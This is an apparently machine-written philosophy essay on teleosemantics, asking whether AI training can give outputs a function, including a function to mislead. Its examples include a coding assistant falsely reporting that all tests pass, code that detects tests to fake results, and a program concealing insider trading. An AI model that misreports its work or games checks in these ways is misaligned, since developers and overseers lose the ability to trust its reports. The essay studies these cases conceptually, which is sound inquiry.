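# Teleosemantics and training history: can training give an AI system's outputs a purpose, including a purpose to mislead?

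## Functions, selection and how AI systems are trained

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which what a mental state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Its proponents usually take a thing's function to be the effect for which natural selection, or a process like it, favoured things of that type. They developed these theories for animals and people, and two of the founders, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, each published a version in 1984. Training an AI system makes some kinds of output more likely and others less likely. If training resembles selection closely enough, the system's outputs could have functions too, and one of those functions could be to mislead.

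A developer asks a coding assistant whether a program passes its tests. The assistant says that all the tests pass, but two of them fail, so the developer now believes something false. Whether the assistant intended to mislead is part of an unsettled dispute about machine minds, but its training history looks easier to study. If training favoured accurate reports and this one went wrong, the answer is an error. If training favoured short, confident reports, and some false ones were favoured too because they were short and confident, the false belief is a by-product. If raters gave higher scores whenever they believed the work was finished, and false reports became common because they produced this belief, then producing the false belief is, on the face of it, what such reports are for.

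### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both effects are regular, and doctors find the noise useful. But only the pumping explains why hearts exist, because it helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected effect, which makes it the heart's function on the selected-effects (or etiological) account.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This formula is too loose, as a counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* shows. A man grips a live pole, and the current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and the current keeps his grip in place, so by Wright's formula the function of his grip is to let the current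 through, which is absurd. Later writers therefore specified that selection must explain why X is there. Karen Neander's 1991 definition, which she wrote for physiology, is roughly that the function of an organ is to do what organs of its type did to help the organism's ancestors reproduce, where that contribution caused selection to favour the genes behind the organ. A particular heart therefore has its function because of what earlier hearts did, even if it has never pumped anything itself.

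This account distinguishes a part's function from effects it has by luck. Noses hold up glasses, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), but that is not why we have noses. The account also allows a part to fail at its function. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we call the gland damaged. Robert Cummins instead identifies a part's function with what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. On his account, a heart with a hole in its septum, too weak to keep the animal alive, lacks the function of pumping enough blood. Cummins accepts that result, and Paul Davies has argued that biologists can do without a notion of malfunction. Losing that notion would be more serious for a theory of representation, as the next part shows.

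A function sets a descriptive standard. Biologists who call a gland defective are not making a moral criticism of it. Likewise, "the function of these reports is to mislead" would not by itself imply that anyone had done wrong. Functions also change. An emu's wings no longer have the function of flight, although selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying. Feathers may have spread first as mating displays, later because they kept animals warm, and later still because they made good flight surfaces. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith, among others, therefore tie a trait's function to recent selection. The same issue arises for AI systems, because they pass through several stages of training with different standards of success.

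### From failure to falsehood

Philosophers of mind turned to functions to explain how a mental state can be mistaken. A theory on which a mental state represents whatever causes it can't explain this. If you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat, the paper has caused your "cat" state, so by this theory the state means "cat or crumpled paper" and you were right. The same reasoning would make every other error correct. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

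Measuring how much information an internal state carries does not show whether it misrepresents the world. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the case of a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. At first she reaches to the left for things on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet her internal states carry exactly as much information about the scene as anyone else's, since the flipped image depends on the world just as systematically as the normal one does.

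A function supplies the missing standard, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Godfrey-Smith (1998) says in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* that these theories explain error better than their naturalistic rivals do. Teleosemanticists disagree about exactly how a function fixes what a state means, and their usual example is a frog.

A frog shoots out its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing it sees. In a pond, it mostly catches flies this way, but it will also snap at small dark pellets that an experimenter rolls past it. Does the frog's visual state misrepresent the pellet?

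Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, meaning what it came to be used for carrying information about. This leaves open what the frog's state represents, and Dretske himself saw the same difficulty with some ocean bacteria. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen, but a bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. One can then describe their magnets as wrongly indicating oxygen-free sediment or as correctly indicating the local magnetic field, and their function fits both descriptions.

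Millikan focuses on the state's consumer, the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. The presence of food is therefore one of what she calls the Normal conditions, the circumstances in which past systems of the type performed the function that explains their survival. On her account, the state means "frog food there", so it is false when a pellet triggers it.

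Papineau begins with desires. On his account, a desire's content is the effect for which selection favoured it, and a belief is true if conditions are such that acting on it would satisfy the desire. If we grant the frog something like a desire for food and something like a belief about where the food is, the belief is false when the frog snaps at a pellet.

On Neander's view, what the state means depends on the system that produces it. The frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things. It is not sensitive to nutrition, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. So the state means something like "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog is right about the pellet. Frogs can still be wrong on her view, as when frogs with certain brain injuries try to catch the experimenter's hand.

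So the same frog with the same ancestors is mistaken on Millikan's theory and correct on Neander's. As long as the theories disagree in this way, I would not expect a complete record of an AI system's training to settle what its internal states mean any better than the frog's ancestry does. The narrower question about the test report is which effect explains why such reports persist, and we can make progress on it without first deciding what any state inside the assistant represents. All four theories also make history essential, which raises an awkward question about a creature or machine that has the right structure but no history.

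### Selection of and selection for

Fodor also raised an objection that threatens functions themselves. Suppose that in the frog's pond all the flies are small, dark, moving things and all the small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Fodor asked what could make it true that selection favoured catching flies rather than catching small, dark, moving things.

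The usual answer relies on a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in 1984 using a child's toy. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, describes the toy as a stack of platforms whose holes get smaller towards the base. The balls inside differ in size and colour, and the smallest are all green, so only small green balls reach the bottom when the toy is shaken. There has been selection of green balls, but selection only for smallness, because size got the balls through the holes and colour made no difference. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines the terms for organisms: there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the cause. In the evolution of hearts, for example, there was selection of hearts that make noise, but selection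 for pumping.

Varying size and color separately shows which one the sorting machine selects for. A large green ball stays near the top and a small red one falls through, so the machine selects for size. Fodor discussed a variant with marbles and conceded that the workings of the machine settle the matter in that case. Sober replied that nature contains such mechanisms too, and that biologists have excellent evidence about some of them, such as resistance to DDT in farm pests. The same test makes sense for AI training, at least in principle. One could hold fixed how confident a report sounds, vary whether the rater ends up believing something false, and see whether the score changes.

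The toy has limits. Its balls never change or multiply, and it works by holding some of them back. Luque objects that selection does not need a filter, and he built a computer game to show it. A blue ball makes two copies of itself in every generation and a red ball makes one. Nothing dies. By the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones, and there has been selection for being blue although no ball has failed to get through anything. (Whether the training of a neural network belongs with either picture is a hard question, and it depends on the mathematics.)

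The distinction also does not single out one link in a causal chain. In Neander's example, a gene in antelopes alters their haemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen. The antelopes can then graze higher up, where the summer pasture is richer, so they are better fed and leave more young. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, because each is a step by which the gene spread, unlike a side effect such as the thump of the heart. The frog's case has the same structure, which is why pointing to causes answers Fodor's objection without settling what the frog sees. The test report may have it too. If a report earns its score through what the rater comes to believe, the belief and the score are both links in the chain.

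### Four things "purpose" can mean

In everyday speech, "purpose" can mean a function, an intention, a designer's aim or what someone means by a message, and arguments about AI deception often shift between these meanings.

An intention belongs to an agent and helps to cause what the agent does. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) gives the example of someone who goes to the refrigerator to get food, and an explanation of the trip that left out this goal would be inadequate. An object can also have a purpose because its designer intended it to. A potter may make a pot for storing grain, and a laptop's trackpad is for moving the cursor, but the pot and the trackpad have no intentions themselves. A heart's function requires neither kind of intention, since hearts have no designer and don't intend anything.

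The content of a message is what has to be so for the message to be true. In Millikan's example, a beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive for cover. The content of the splash is that there is danger, and its function is to get other beavers under water. On Millikan's theory the two are connected, because diving helped past beavers only when there was danger. But a splash can be false and still have its usual effect, if the others dive when nothing is wrong. It can also be true and fail to perform its function, if there is a predator and the others ignore the splash.

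In the earlier example, an assistant falsely reports that all tests pass. The company that built the assistant presumably wanted accurate reports, and whether the assistant intended anything is in dispute. The report's function, if it has one, depends on which effects of earlier reports made reports like it more likely. Even if the company wanted accurate reports, their function may not be to inform, since training may have favoured something the company did not want. A function to mislead would not show that the assistant means to mislead anyone. Whether such a function is enough to justify the word "deception" depends on how one defines deception.

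Natural selection has no aims, but the people who train an AI system do, and they choose the standard for success in training. So a function that comes from training may depend on somebody's intention, unlike the function of the heart.

### How developers train a language model

The selected-effects idea applies to more than genes. Papineau appeals to learning, Dretske to conditioning and Millikan to the spread of ideas and practices, while Justin Garson has proposed a wider account that covers selection within a single lifetime. Landau and Keren (2026) apply this literature to machine learning in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They observe that it is hard to explain language models with a theory that bases content on biological evolution alone, and they point to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who allows functions to come from learning and feedback. Whether that works depends on what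 training consists of.

A language model is a neural network, a calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. To produce an answer, a program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Training changes the weights, usually by gradient descent. In gradient descent, a program calculates which small change to the weights would most reduce the measured error, makes that change and repeats the process with new material.

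Pre-training is the first stage. The network's weights start at random values, and the training program runs through an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. At each point the network predicts the next piece of text, and the program adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually follows more probable. The program judges each prediction only against the text, so if a web page contains a falsehood, the falsehood is the correct prediction at that point, and predicting the truth instead counts as an error. Training at this stage doesn't depend on what anyone would believe after reading the predictions, because nobody has to read them.

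A pre-trained model continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions. On a web page, a question may be followed by another question or an advertisement. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on material they have chosen, such as thousands of requests paired with good replies. People write the replies, or a model produces them and people or other programs choose which to keep. The training method can be the same as before, with the model predicting the next piece of text and its weights changing slightly. But people or programs now decide which replies to include, and they can accept a false reply because it is persuasive.

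In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs and something scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Asking people about every reply would take too long, so developers train a second model to predict these choices and let it do most of the scoring. The raters' beliefs about the replies they chose can therefore affect the scores of many replies that no person saw.

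The score can also come from a program. For a mathematical problem, a checker compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming task, the checker runs the code against a set of tests. Sometimes another language model grades the output against written criteria. None of these methods requires a person to form a belief about the output, but an output can still score well without doing what the developers wanted. For instance, code can detect the tests and return the expected results without solving the problem.

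The stages of training differ in whether an output's effect on a reader can influence what the model does later. It can when human judgements pick the examples or set the scores, but not in pre-training, except insofar as readers helped shape the training text. Developers mix and repeat the later stages, and every stage adjusts weights set by earlier ones. The finished model contains no record of which stage made a particular kind of answer likely, so finding out means looking at the training data, the scores and the intermediate versions of the model, if the developer kept them.

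## The case that training gives states and outputs functions

Philosophers who think that training gives an AI system functions rely on an older claim that an individual animal can acquire new functions by learning, without any change to its genes.

### Functions from learning

Fred Dretske developed this claim in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar only while a tone is sounding. Some state in the rat's brain already indicates the tone, because it occurs when the tone sounds and seldom otherwise, but at first it has no particular effect on what the rat does. After enough trials with food, the state makes the rat press the bar, and it has come to do so because it indicates the tone. If the state had occurred at random, pressing during it would not have brought food often enough for learning to connect the two. In Dretske's terms, learning has recruited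 the state as a cause of the movement, which gives the state the function of indicating the tone. If a squeaking door sets off the state a month later, the state misrepresents what is happening.

Dretske distinguished what sets off a piece of behaviour from what made the animal behave that way in general. When a rat has been trained to press a bar at the sound of a tone, the tone sets off each press, and the earlier trials explain why the tone leads the rat to press when it might have led it to freeze. The distinction fits a chatbot fairly well. A user's question sets off the answer, and training explains why a question of that kind leads to an answer of that kind. Dretske also thought that natural selection explains why a population consists of animals with certain reflexes but not why a particular animal has them, whereas learning can explain the behaviour of a particular animal because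 it changes that animal. In this respect a network is more like the rat than like a species, because training adjusted the same weights that later produce the answers.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea first identifies a system's functions, then uses them to explain what its internal states represent. Roughly, an outcome is what he calls a task function of a system if the system brings it about from a range of starting points and in varied conditions, and if bringing it about in the past helps to explain why the system still works as it does. Natural selection can provide that explanation, and so can learning from feedback. For example, someone who practises basketball for months, adjusting when she misses, may learn to score from many places on the court. Scoring is then a task function. If a state in her brain correlates with her distance from the hoop, and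 the correlation is part of how she scores, the state represents that distance.

On this approach, to learn what an AI system's states and outputs are for, we should first find out which outcomes its training scores depended on, mostly by examining the data, raters and scoring programs.

### Two conditions for being about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, applied this tradition to language models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and turns the vectors back into text. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether any of these vectors is about a dog or a city, or whether they reflect only other text. The question goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compared a program that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to other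 entries.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call a state referentially grounded if it connects to something in the world independently of anyone's interpretation. In the published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they set two conditions. The state must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the thing, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. Information alone is not enough, because every effect carries information about its cause and because information can't account for error, as the prism glasses case showed.

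Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that even a system that has only received text can meet the causal condition, because people wrote the text, and what people write depends on what they have seen and done. Most of us, for example, have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can think and talk about it because our words connect to it through a chain of other people. On their view, a language model is a further link in such a chain. They concede a substantial difference, since a person can also go and look at things, whereas a text-only model depends on other people's words for everything.

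They think the selection condition is much harder to meet. The model's proximate function, as they call it, is to predict the next piece of text, which involves nothing outside the text. They then ask whether training also selects for an ultimate function, something the model achieves by predicting text and that depends on the world outside the text, such as describing that world accurately.

### Fine-tuning for accuracy

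Their most direct argument comes from fine-tuning. They imagine a model that already follows instructions fairly well. Judges look at pairs of its answers and choose the one with more truth and less falsehood in it, ignoring everything else. A program then changes the weights to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. (Developers call this method direct preference optimisation. Unlike RLHF, it does not need a second model to predict the judges' choices.)

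The judges' choice of answer now depends on facts about the world. Suppose some pattern of activity in the network carries information about which river runs through which city. Answers that draw on this pattern tend to be true, so the judges prefer them, and the weights change so that the pattern influences what the model writes more. The pattern gains this influence because of the information it carries, much as the state in the rat's brain gained control of the bar press. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the pattern acquires the function of carrying that information.

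A model can meet this condition and still get many things wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model that sometimes invents facts may still have grounded states, since a state with the function of tracking rivers can fail to track them. They extend the argument to other standards that developers use in fine-tuning, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because whether advice helped or hurt somebody also depends on more than its wording.

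The conclusion depends on the judges in this example being ideal. Real raters choose the answer they believe to be true, or the one they like, and often have no time to check. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* therefore argues that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs instead of the world. If that is right, Coelho Mollo and Millière have misidentified what the model's states represent. The states could still have functions, because they would persist by helping the model match what raters believe.

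Grindrod (2024) raises another objection in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Fine-tuning is a small part of making a language model, and GPT-3 was already impressive before anyone fine-tuned it to be a chatbot. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a system's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and meaning are separate matters. Some simple animals have states that represent things, and a complex system might produce impressive output without having any such states.

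This reply seems right as far as it goes, since the size of a training stage does not determine whether it set a standard of success. But it does not settle how much of the network the new standard applies to. Fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities that pre-training built. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects on which the raters attended to accuracy, so fine-tuning might give a model grounded states about medicine but none about medieval coinage. Whether the model represents anything about medieval coins would then depend on pre-training.

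### Text prediction and board games

Their argument that pre-training can be enough is more tentative. There are far more ways of describing a situation than there are situations. A network could memorise the descriptions, or it could track the situation behind them and use that to predict what a writer would say next. Tracking the situation takes much less storage and also works for sentences the network has never seen. So training for prediction alone should favour internal states that track the things people write about, at least where those things have a simple enough structure.

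The best evidence comes from Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opposing discs they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to guess from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe guessed wrong only 1.7% of the time.

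A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers altered the network's activity to see whether its predictions changed. In one such experiment, Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the part of the activity that encoded one disc as the opponent's so that it encoded the disc as the player's own. The predictions changed as one would expect if the disc really had been the player's own. So the network was using this internal record of the board to make its predictions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that the record arose because it made them better. On their view, the record's function is to carry information about the board, and it is wrong whenever it doesn't match the actual position.

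They don't expect this to carry over easily to ordinary text. Othello has a fixed set of pieces and positions, and its rules determine exactly which moves are legal, while most writing follows no such rules. They therefore claim only that pre-training can produce such functions in limited areas.

Grindrod doubts that prediction alone can produce functions that involve the world, and asks us to imagine a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. A model trained on text in this language would presumably predict it well and produce convincing new text, so good prediction doesn't require such functions. The objection affects the Othello result too. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of Othello are essentially a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. The network's training history fits both the claim that its record tracks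 a board and the claim that it tracks the grammar of a list of moves. This is the same problem as the frog's, where the two candidates were flies and small, dark, moving things. Either way, the record is supposed to match something and can fail to match it.

### Weights and words

Goldstein and Levinstein apply the idea of function to the network's weights. On their account, a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, or measured error. Configurations that reduce the loss tend to stay, as traits that raise fitness do. The crucial difference they see is that mutations are random, while the changes gradient descent makes are not. They don't think this matters to teleosemantics, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

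That is quick, since it is disputed whether gradient descent explains why anything in a network is there in the way that selection explains why hearts are. Goldstein and Levinstein also need a further step, because they want to show that a network's activations represent the world. Activations are temporary patterns of activity that arise while the network processes a particular text, whereas the weights last. The further step is probably that the weights have the function of producing activations that track whatever helps with prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest this when they say that a model would predict the words of a physics textbook better if it had some internal understanding of physics.

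After rejecting these attempts to find mental content in language models, Grindrod turns to the words themselves. Ruth Millikan treats words and grammatical forms as conventions that people copy from one another, so each use belongs to a family line of earlier uses. The line continues because speakers and hearers both benefit when hearers respond in the usual way. Producing that response is the stabilizing function of the word or form. The stabilizing function of the declarative mood, which we use to state things, is to give hearers true beliefs. A particular statement has this function even if nobody believes it, because the function comes from the family line.

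An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand has not used the sentence, because the sentence's function for speakers and hearers does not help explain why the marks are there. Grindrod argues that such functions do help explain a language model's output. The training text records people using words for their own purposes, and a good model becomes sensitive to the factors that led them to use each word where they did. Grindrod denies this of a bigram model, a much simpler program that picks a likely next word by looking only at the word before.

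A sharp line is hard to see here. A bigram model writes "you" after "thank" because people say "thank you", and people say it because it is useful. Perhaps large models differ only in how much of the reason for a word's use affects when they produce it. Grindrod acknowledges that usefulness explains a model's words differently from how it explains ours, through a massive analysis of past usage, and calls this a particular, non-human way of using words meaningfully.

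If Grindrod is right, a sentence from an AI system can have two functions that conflict. When the coding assistant falsely reports that all the tests pass, its report has the function, as an English statement, of giving the developer a true belief. But because this model's training made such reports common, the report may also have the function of getting a high score by making raters think the work is finished. The same conflict occurs when people lie. A liar uses a statement, whose public function is to inform, for a contrary purpose, and the lie works because hearers respond to it as they would to any other statement.

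Some families of text may even have the public function of misleading readers. Fraudsters copy certain forms of email because recipients fall for them, so by Millikan's reasoning, deception explains why those forms survive. A model that learned such a form in pre-training and reproduces it would be adding a new member to that family.

### Answers that nobody has given before

Nearly every answer a chatbot gives is a new string of words with no past effects, so how can such an answer have a function?

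An output's newness alone doesn't prevent it from having a function. Every heart is new too, and outputs belong to types as hearts do. A coding assistant may never have reported on a particular program before, but during training it may have written thousands of reports confidently stating that the work was complete. Because the same weights produce all its reports, a high score for one of these would also have made similar reports about other programs more likely.

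But an output belongs to many types at once. "All 14 tests pass" is an English sentence, a report with a number in it, a confident claim, a claim of success and, in this case, a falsehood. The relevant type is the one whose shared feature explains the scores, as size explained which balls got through Sober's toy.

Types can't do all the work, however, because a particular answer seems to have a particular job. This report is supposed to tell this developer about these 14 tests, and no earlier report had that job. Millikan faced the same problem in biology, and in 1984 she dealt with it by distinguishing relational, adapted and derived functions. Her example is a chameleon. (Real chameleons change colour largely to signal to one another and to control their temperature, but suppose they do it for camouflage.)

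The mechanism that colours a chameleon's skin has the function of making the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on. Millikan calls this a relational function, because matching is a relation between the skin and the background. While a chameleon sits on a branch with a particular mottling of grey and green, the mechanism also has the more specific function of producing that mottling, which is an adapted function. The mottled pattern on the skin has a function too, which is to hide the chameleon from predators. This is a derived function, because the pattern gets it from the mechanism that produced it. The pattern has this function even if no chameleon has had exactly this pattern before, because it was produced by the same mechanism that enabled ancestral chameleons to survive by matching their skin to their backgrounds.

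A honeybee's dance works in the same way, and it also has a meaning. The angle and length of a bee's dance vary with the direction and distance of the nectar it has found. The system that produces dances has the relational function of making them correspond to where the nectar is. A dance about a patch that flowered this morning has the derived function of sending other bees to that patch. It does this by having a shape that corresponds to a place, so it is false if there is no nectar there.

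Suppose a tenant pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks whether she may sublet her flat. The chatbot writes, "Only with the landlord's written consent, under clause 7." Nobody has asked about this lease before. Suppose also that during fine-tuning, raters checked each answer against the relevant document and preferred the accurate ones. Training then favoured whatever in the network makes answers agree with the document in the conversation, and that part of the network has a relational function. With this lease in the conversation, its adapted function is to produce an answer that agrees with the lease about subletting. The answer has the derived function of giving the tenant a true belief about what her lease allows. If clause 7 is actually about pets, the answer has failed to perform its function, even though no answer about this lease appeared in training.

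If the raters instead never opened the documents and preferred answers that cited a clause and sounded sure, training favoured answers that seemed well founded to the person reading them. The derived function of the answer the tenant receives is then to seem well founded to her, and it may perform that function while sending her to the wrong clause. Under Millikan's distinctions, the new answer has a function either way, but identifying that function requires knowing what the raters were responding to.

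Some evidence suggests that networks learn general relations of this sort, and not only lists of cases. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the researchers trained Othello-GPT on games from only three of these openings and found that it did equally well on games from the fourth. It could also predict the permissible moves on boards that no legal sequence of moves produces. Whatever keeps track of the board in this network works for positions absent from its training, as the chameleon's skin mechanism works on an unfamiliar branch.

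Derived functions may also explain what models do with examples in a prompt. If a user gives a capable model a few colour names with the numerical codes that computer screens use for them, the model can often supply the code for another colour, such as cyan. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the model forms an implicit objective from the examples, and that this objective selects patterns of activity as the model processes the prompt. This is hard to see as selection in its own right, since no weights change and patterns need not persist because earlier answers succeeded. A simpler description is that training favoured a general mechanism for continuing whatever task the examples set, with the prompt as the counterpart of the branch. The answer about cyan would then derive its function from that mechanism.

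All of this depends on the mechanism having a function. If gradient descent is not a form of selection, the part of the network that answers the tenant has no function, so its answer cannot inherit one from it.

### Functions without minds

The philosophers who make this case do not conclude that chatbots understand anything or are conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière say their paper does not address whether language models understand language or have any mental properties, and they don't claim that models know what they mean or have any conception of truth. In their view, states that are about the world may be a crucial step towards understanding but are probably not enough for it. Cells in our visual cortex, one of their examples, have the function of detecting edges, but no one would say that these cells know what an edge is.

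In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may also be unlike ours, because the pressures that shape a network are so unlike those that shaped us. A network might track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but that we have no words for. Describing one of its states as representing "the tests failed" would then be a rough translation at best.

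Intention requires more than representation. Goldstein and Levinstein go further than the others towards attributing minds to language models, and hold that these models have robust internal representations. But they think that beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act, such that a system's behaviour is best explained by its pursuing goals. They find suggestive signs of this when models play games, but judge the evidence inconclusive. A chatbot's answer could therefore have the function of making someone believe something, true or false, while whether the chatbot intends anything remains an open question.

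## The case that a function to mislead is enough for deception

Suppose a chatbot's answer has the function of making its reader believe something false, and the reader believes it. Whether the chatbot has deceived the reader depends on what deception is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people and insects.

### Misleading someone by mistake

You can cause a false belief without deceiving anybody. If you think Sydney is the capital of Australia and tell a friend so, you mislead her by mistake. If you mean to send her a smiling face but tap the sad one, you mislead her by accident. Krstić (2025) gives these examples in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* and counts this distinction among our most basic intuitions about deception. Such mistakes aren't deception because they are failures, and deceiving someone means succeeding at something.

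Alfred Mele disagrees. He once told his son, sincerely but wrongly, that the son's keys were on his desk, and he says he deceived his son without meaning to. This fits one use of the word, since "unless I am deceived" means "unless I am mistaken". But causing a false belief is only part of deceiving, and handing someone an out-of-date map does that too. Most writers on deception therefore look for a further condition that excludes accidents and mistakes. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, call this requirement the Error Condition.

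The traditional view is that you deceive someone only if you intend to give them a false belief. This explains why the false belief is no accident, since the deceiver was trying to produce it. The view also covers a lie that nobody has told before, which has no history to consult. And it matches how we treat people, since we forgive a friend who misinforms us by mistake and resent one who knew better.

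A similar argument applies to AI. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that completes a statement by flipping two coins, one to determine whether it will trade on insider information and the other to determine whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program trades and keeps quiet about it. Those runs look like deceit, but the program did not keep quiet because of any effect on the user. Weighting the coins to make this combination more frequent would not change that. Shkolnikov calls an output "deceit" only if it misrepresents what the system knows and the system intends to mislead and to achieve some objective.

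The coins show that a deceptive-looking pattern is not enough for deception. They lack any connection between the silence and its effect on the user. An intention could supply that connection, but so could selection.

### The firefly's reply

A male *Photinus* firefly flashes as he flies. If a female of his species on the ground flashes back in the right way, he comes down to mate. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, can imitate this reply and eat the males they attract. Biologists call this deception, though fireflies presumably don't intend to give anyone a false belief.

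Artiga and Paternotte see a dilemma here for definitions modelled on human deception. Without an intention, such a definition fails to separate deception from error. With one, it excludes the firefly. Their solution is to replace the intention with a function. On their account, something is deceptive if it meets two conditions:

1. It has the function of causing a misinformative state in someone, or of preventing them from acquiring some piece of information.
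2. It does lead to a misinformative state.

The *Photuris* reply meets the first condition because selection favoured it for making males mistake the sender for a female of their own species. It meets the second whenever a male is fooled. If he flies on, the reply has the same function but has deceived nobody, because "deceive", like "convince", implies success.

By contrast, a tufted capuchin monkey might mistake something harmless for a predator and give an alarm call. The call misinforms the others, and they flee. But such calls exist because they warned of real predators often enough, so this call is an honest error and does not have the function of misinforming anyone.

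Low-ranking capuchins also give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the caller. If the same sound can be honest in one case and deceptive in the other, the function must belong to something narrower than the sound, such as the habit of calling when a dominant monkey is near the food. That habit has the function to mislead if it persists because the others take the call for a warning. (A chatbot's claims of success raise the same difficulty, because true and false claims can use the same words.)

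Artiga and Paternotte don't want to exclude ordinary lies, so they allow functions to come from intentions as well as from selection. Bill Clinton's denial of sexual relations, for example, had the function of producing a false belief because he intended it to. This lets their account cover lies that have no precedent. It also makes the traditional view a special case of theirs, since intention is one of two ways a behaviour can acquire a function to mislead. A critic might object that intentions and histories of selection are too different to share the word "function". Artiga and Paternotte think the word fits both because, in each case, one of a thing's effects explains why it exists.

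Their conditions do not require that the deceiver gain or the victim lose. People tell white lies that help the listener, and in one experiment a fair number of participants told lies that cost them a little and helped someone else much more. Artiga and Paternotte found no real case of animal deception that was altruistic in this way and had to invent some. They take this to show that such cases are rare, not impossible.

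### Deceptive without being deceitful

Krstić applies the idea to human behaviour that people would not call lying. In the preface to *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), he says he first thought of deception as a kind of manipulation, until work by Artiga and Paternotte and by Don Fallis changed his mind. His version has four conditions: the behaviour has a beneficial result, it produces that result by misleading, its function is to mislead, and someone is misled partly because it has that function.

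The function of the firefly's flash is to mislead the male, and the result is that food comes down to her. Only the conditions about function and its success make this deception. The conditions about the result explain why the behaviour exists. Krstić separates them because deception and the result can each occur without the other. Suppose a swindler writes that your uncle in Nigeria has left you a fortune and asks for 10 dollars to release it. If you see through the story but send the money out of pity, he gets his result without deceiving you. If you believe him but don't have 10 dollars, he has deceived you but gets no money.

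The distinction also settles whether fooling a bystander counts as deception. The western hog-nosed snake plays dead, which evolved because it deters predators. Playing dead may also fool an animal that was never going to eat the snake. Krstić counts that as deception, because the function of playing dead is to mislead in a certain kind of situation, whoever is looking.

A deceiver may therefore care only about the result. Krstić calls a person *deceptive* if the function of their behaviour is to mislead and *deceitful* if they intend to mislead by it. His first human example is Penniless, who has spent years on the academic job market and lost faith in his research. Penniless follows the common advice "don't be yourself" and plays a calm professional with a firm grasp of what departments need. His aim is to get the job. But candidates behave like this because committees hire those who give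 that impression, and an honest display of despair would not work. So the function of his performance is to mislead, and he is deceptive without being deceitful.

One might object that Penniless surely knows what impression he is giving, so perhaps he indirectly intends to mislead the committee. Someone who bombs a bus to kill his wife also indirectly intends the other passengers' deaths, because he foresees them and goes ahead. Krstić replies that some candidates never realise that their performance misleads, and you can't indirectly intend something you don't foresee.

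Krstić's clearest example is belladonna. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of this plant to widen their pupils, which people there found beautiful. Recent research suggests that pupils widen when people look at someone who arouses them, and that men find wide pupils in women the most attractive. On his explanation, the extract worked by giving men the false impression that the woman was attracted to them. The women couldn't have known this, so they did not intend to give that impression.

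Something very similar might happen in training. A model could come to produce certain answers because they give raters a false impression, even though nothing in the model represents how the answers work. But the example depends on why the extract worked. If men simply liked wide pupils, as they might like blue eyes, women who used it misled nobody. The same doubt applies to any claim that an AI system's answers scored well by misleading people.

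### Benefit, accuracy and exploitation

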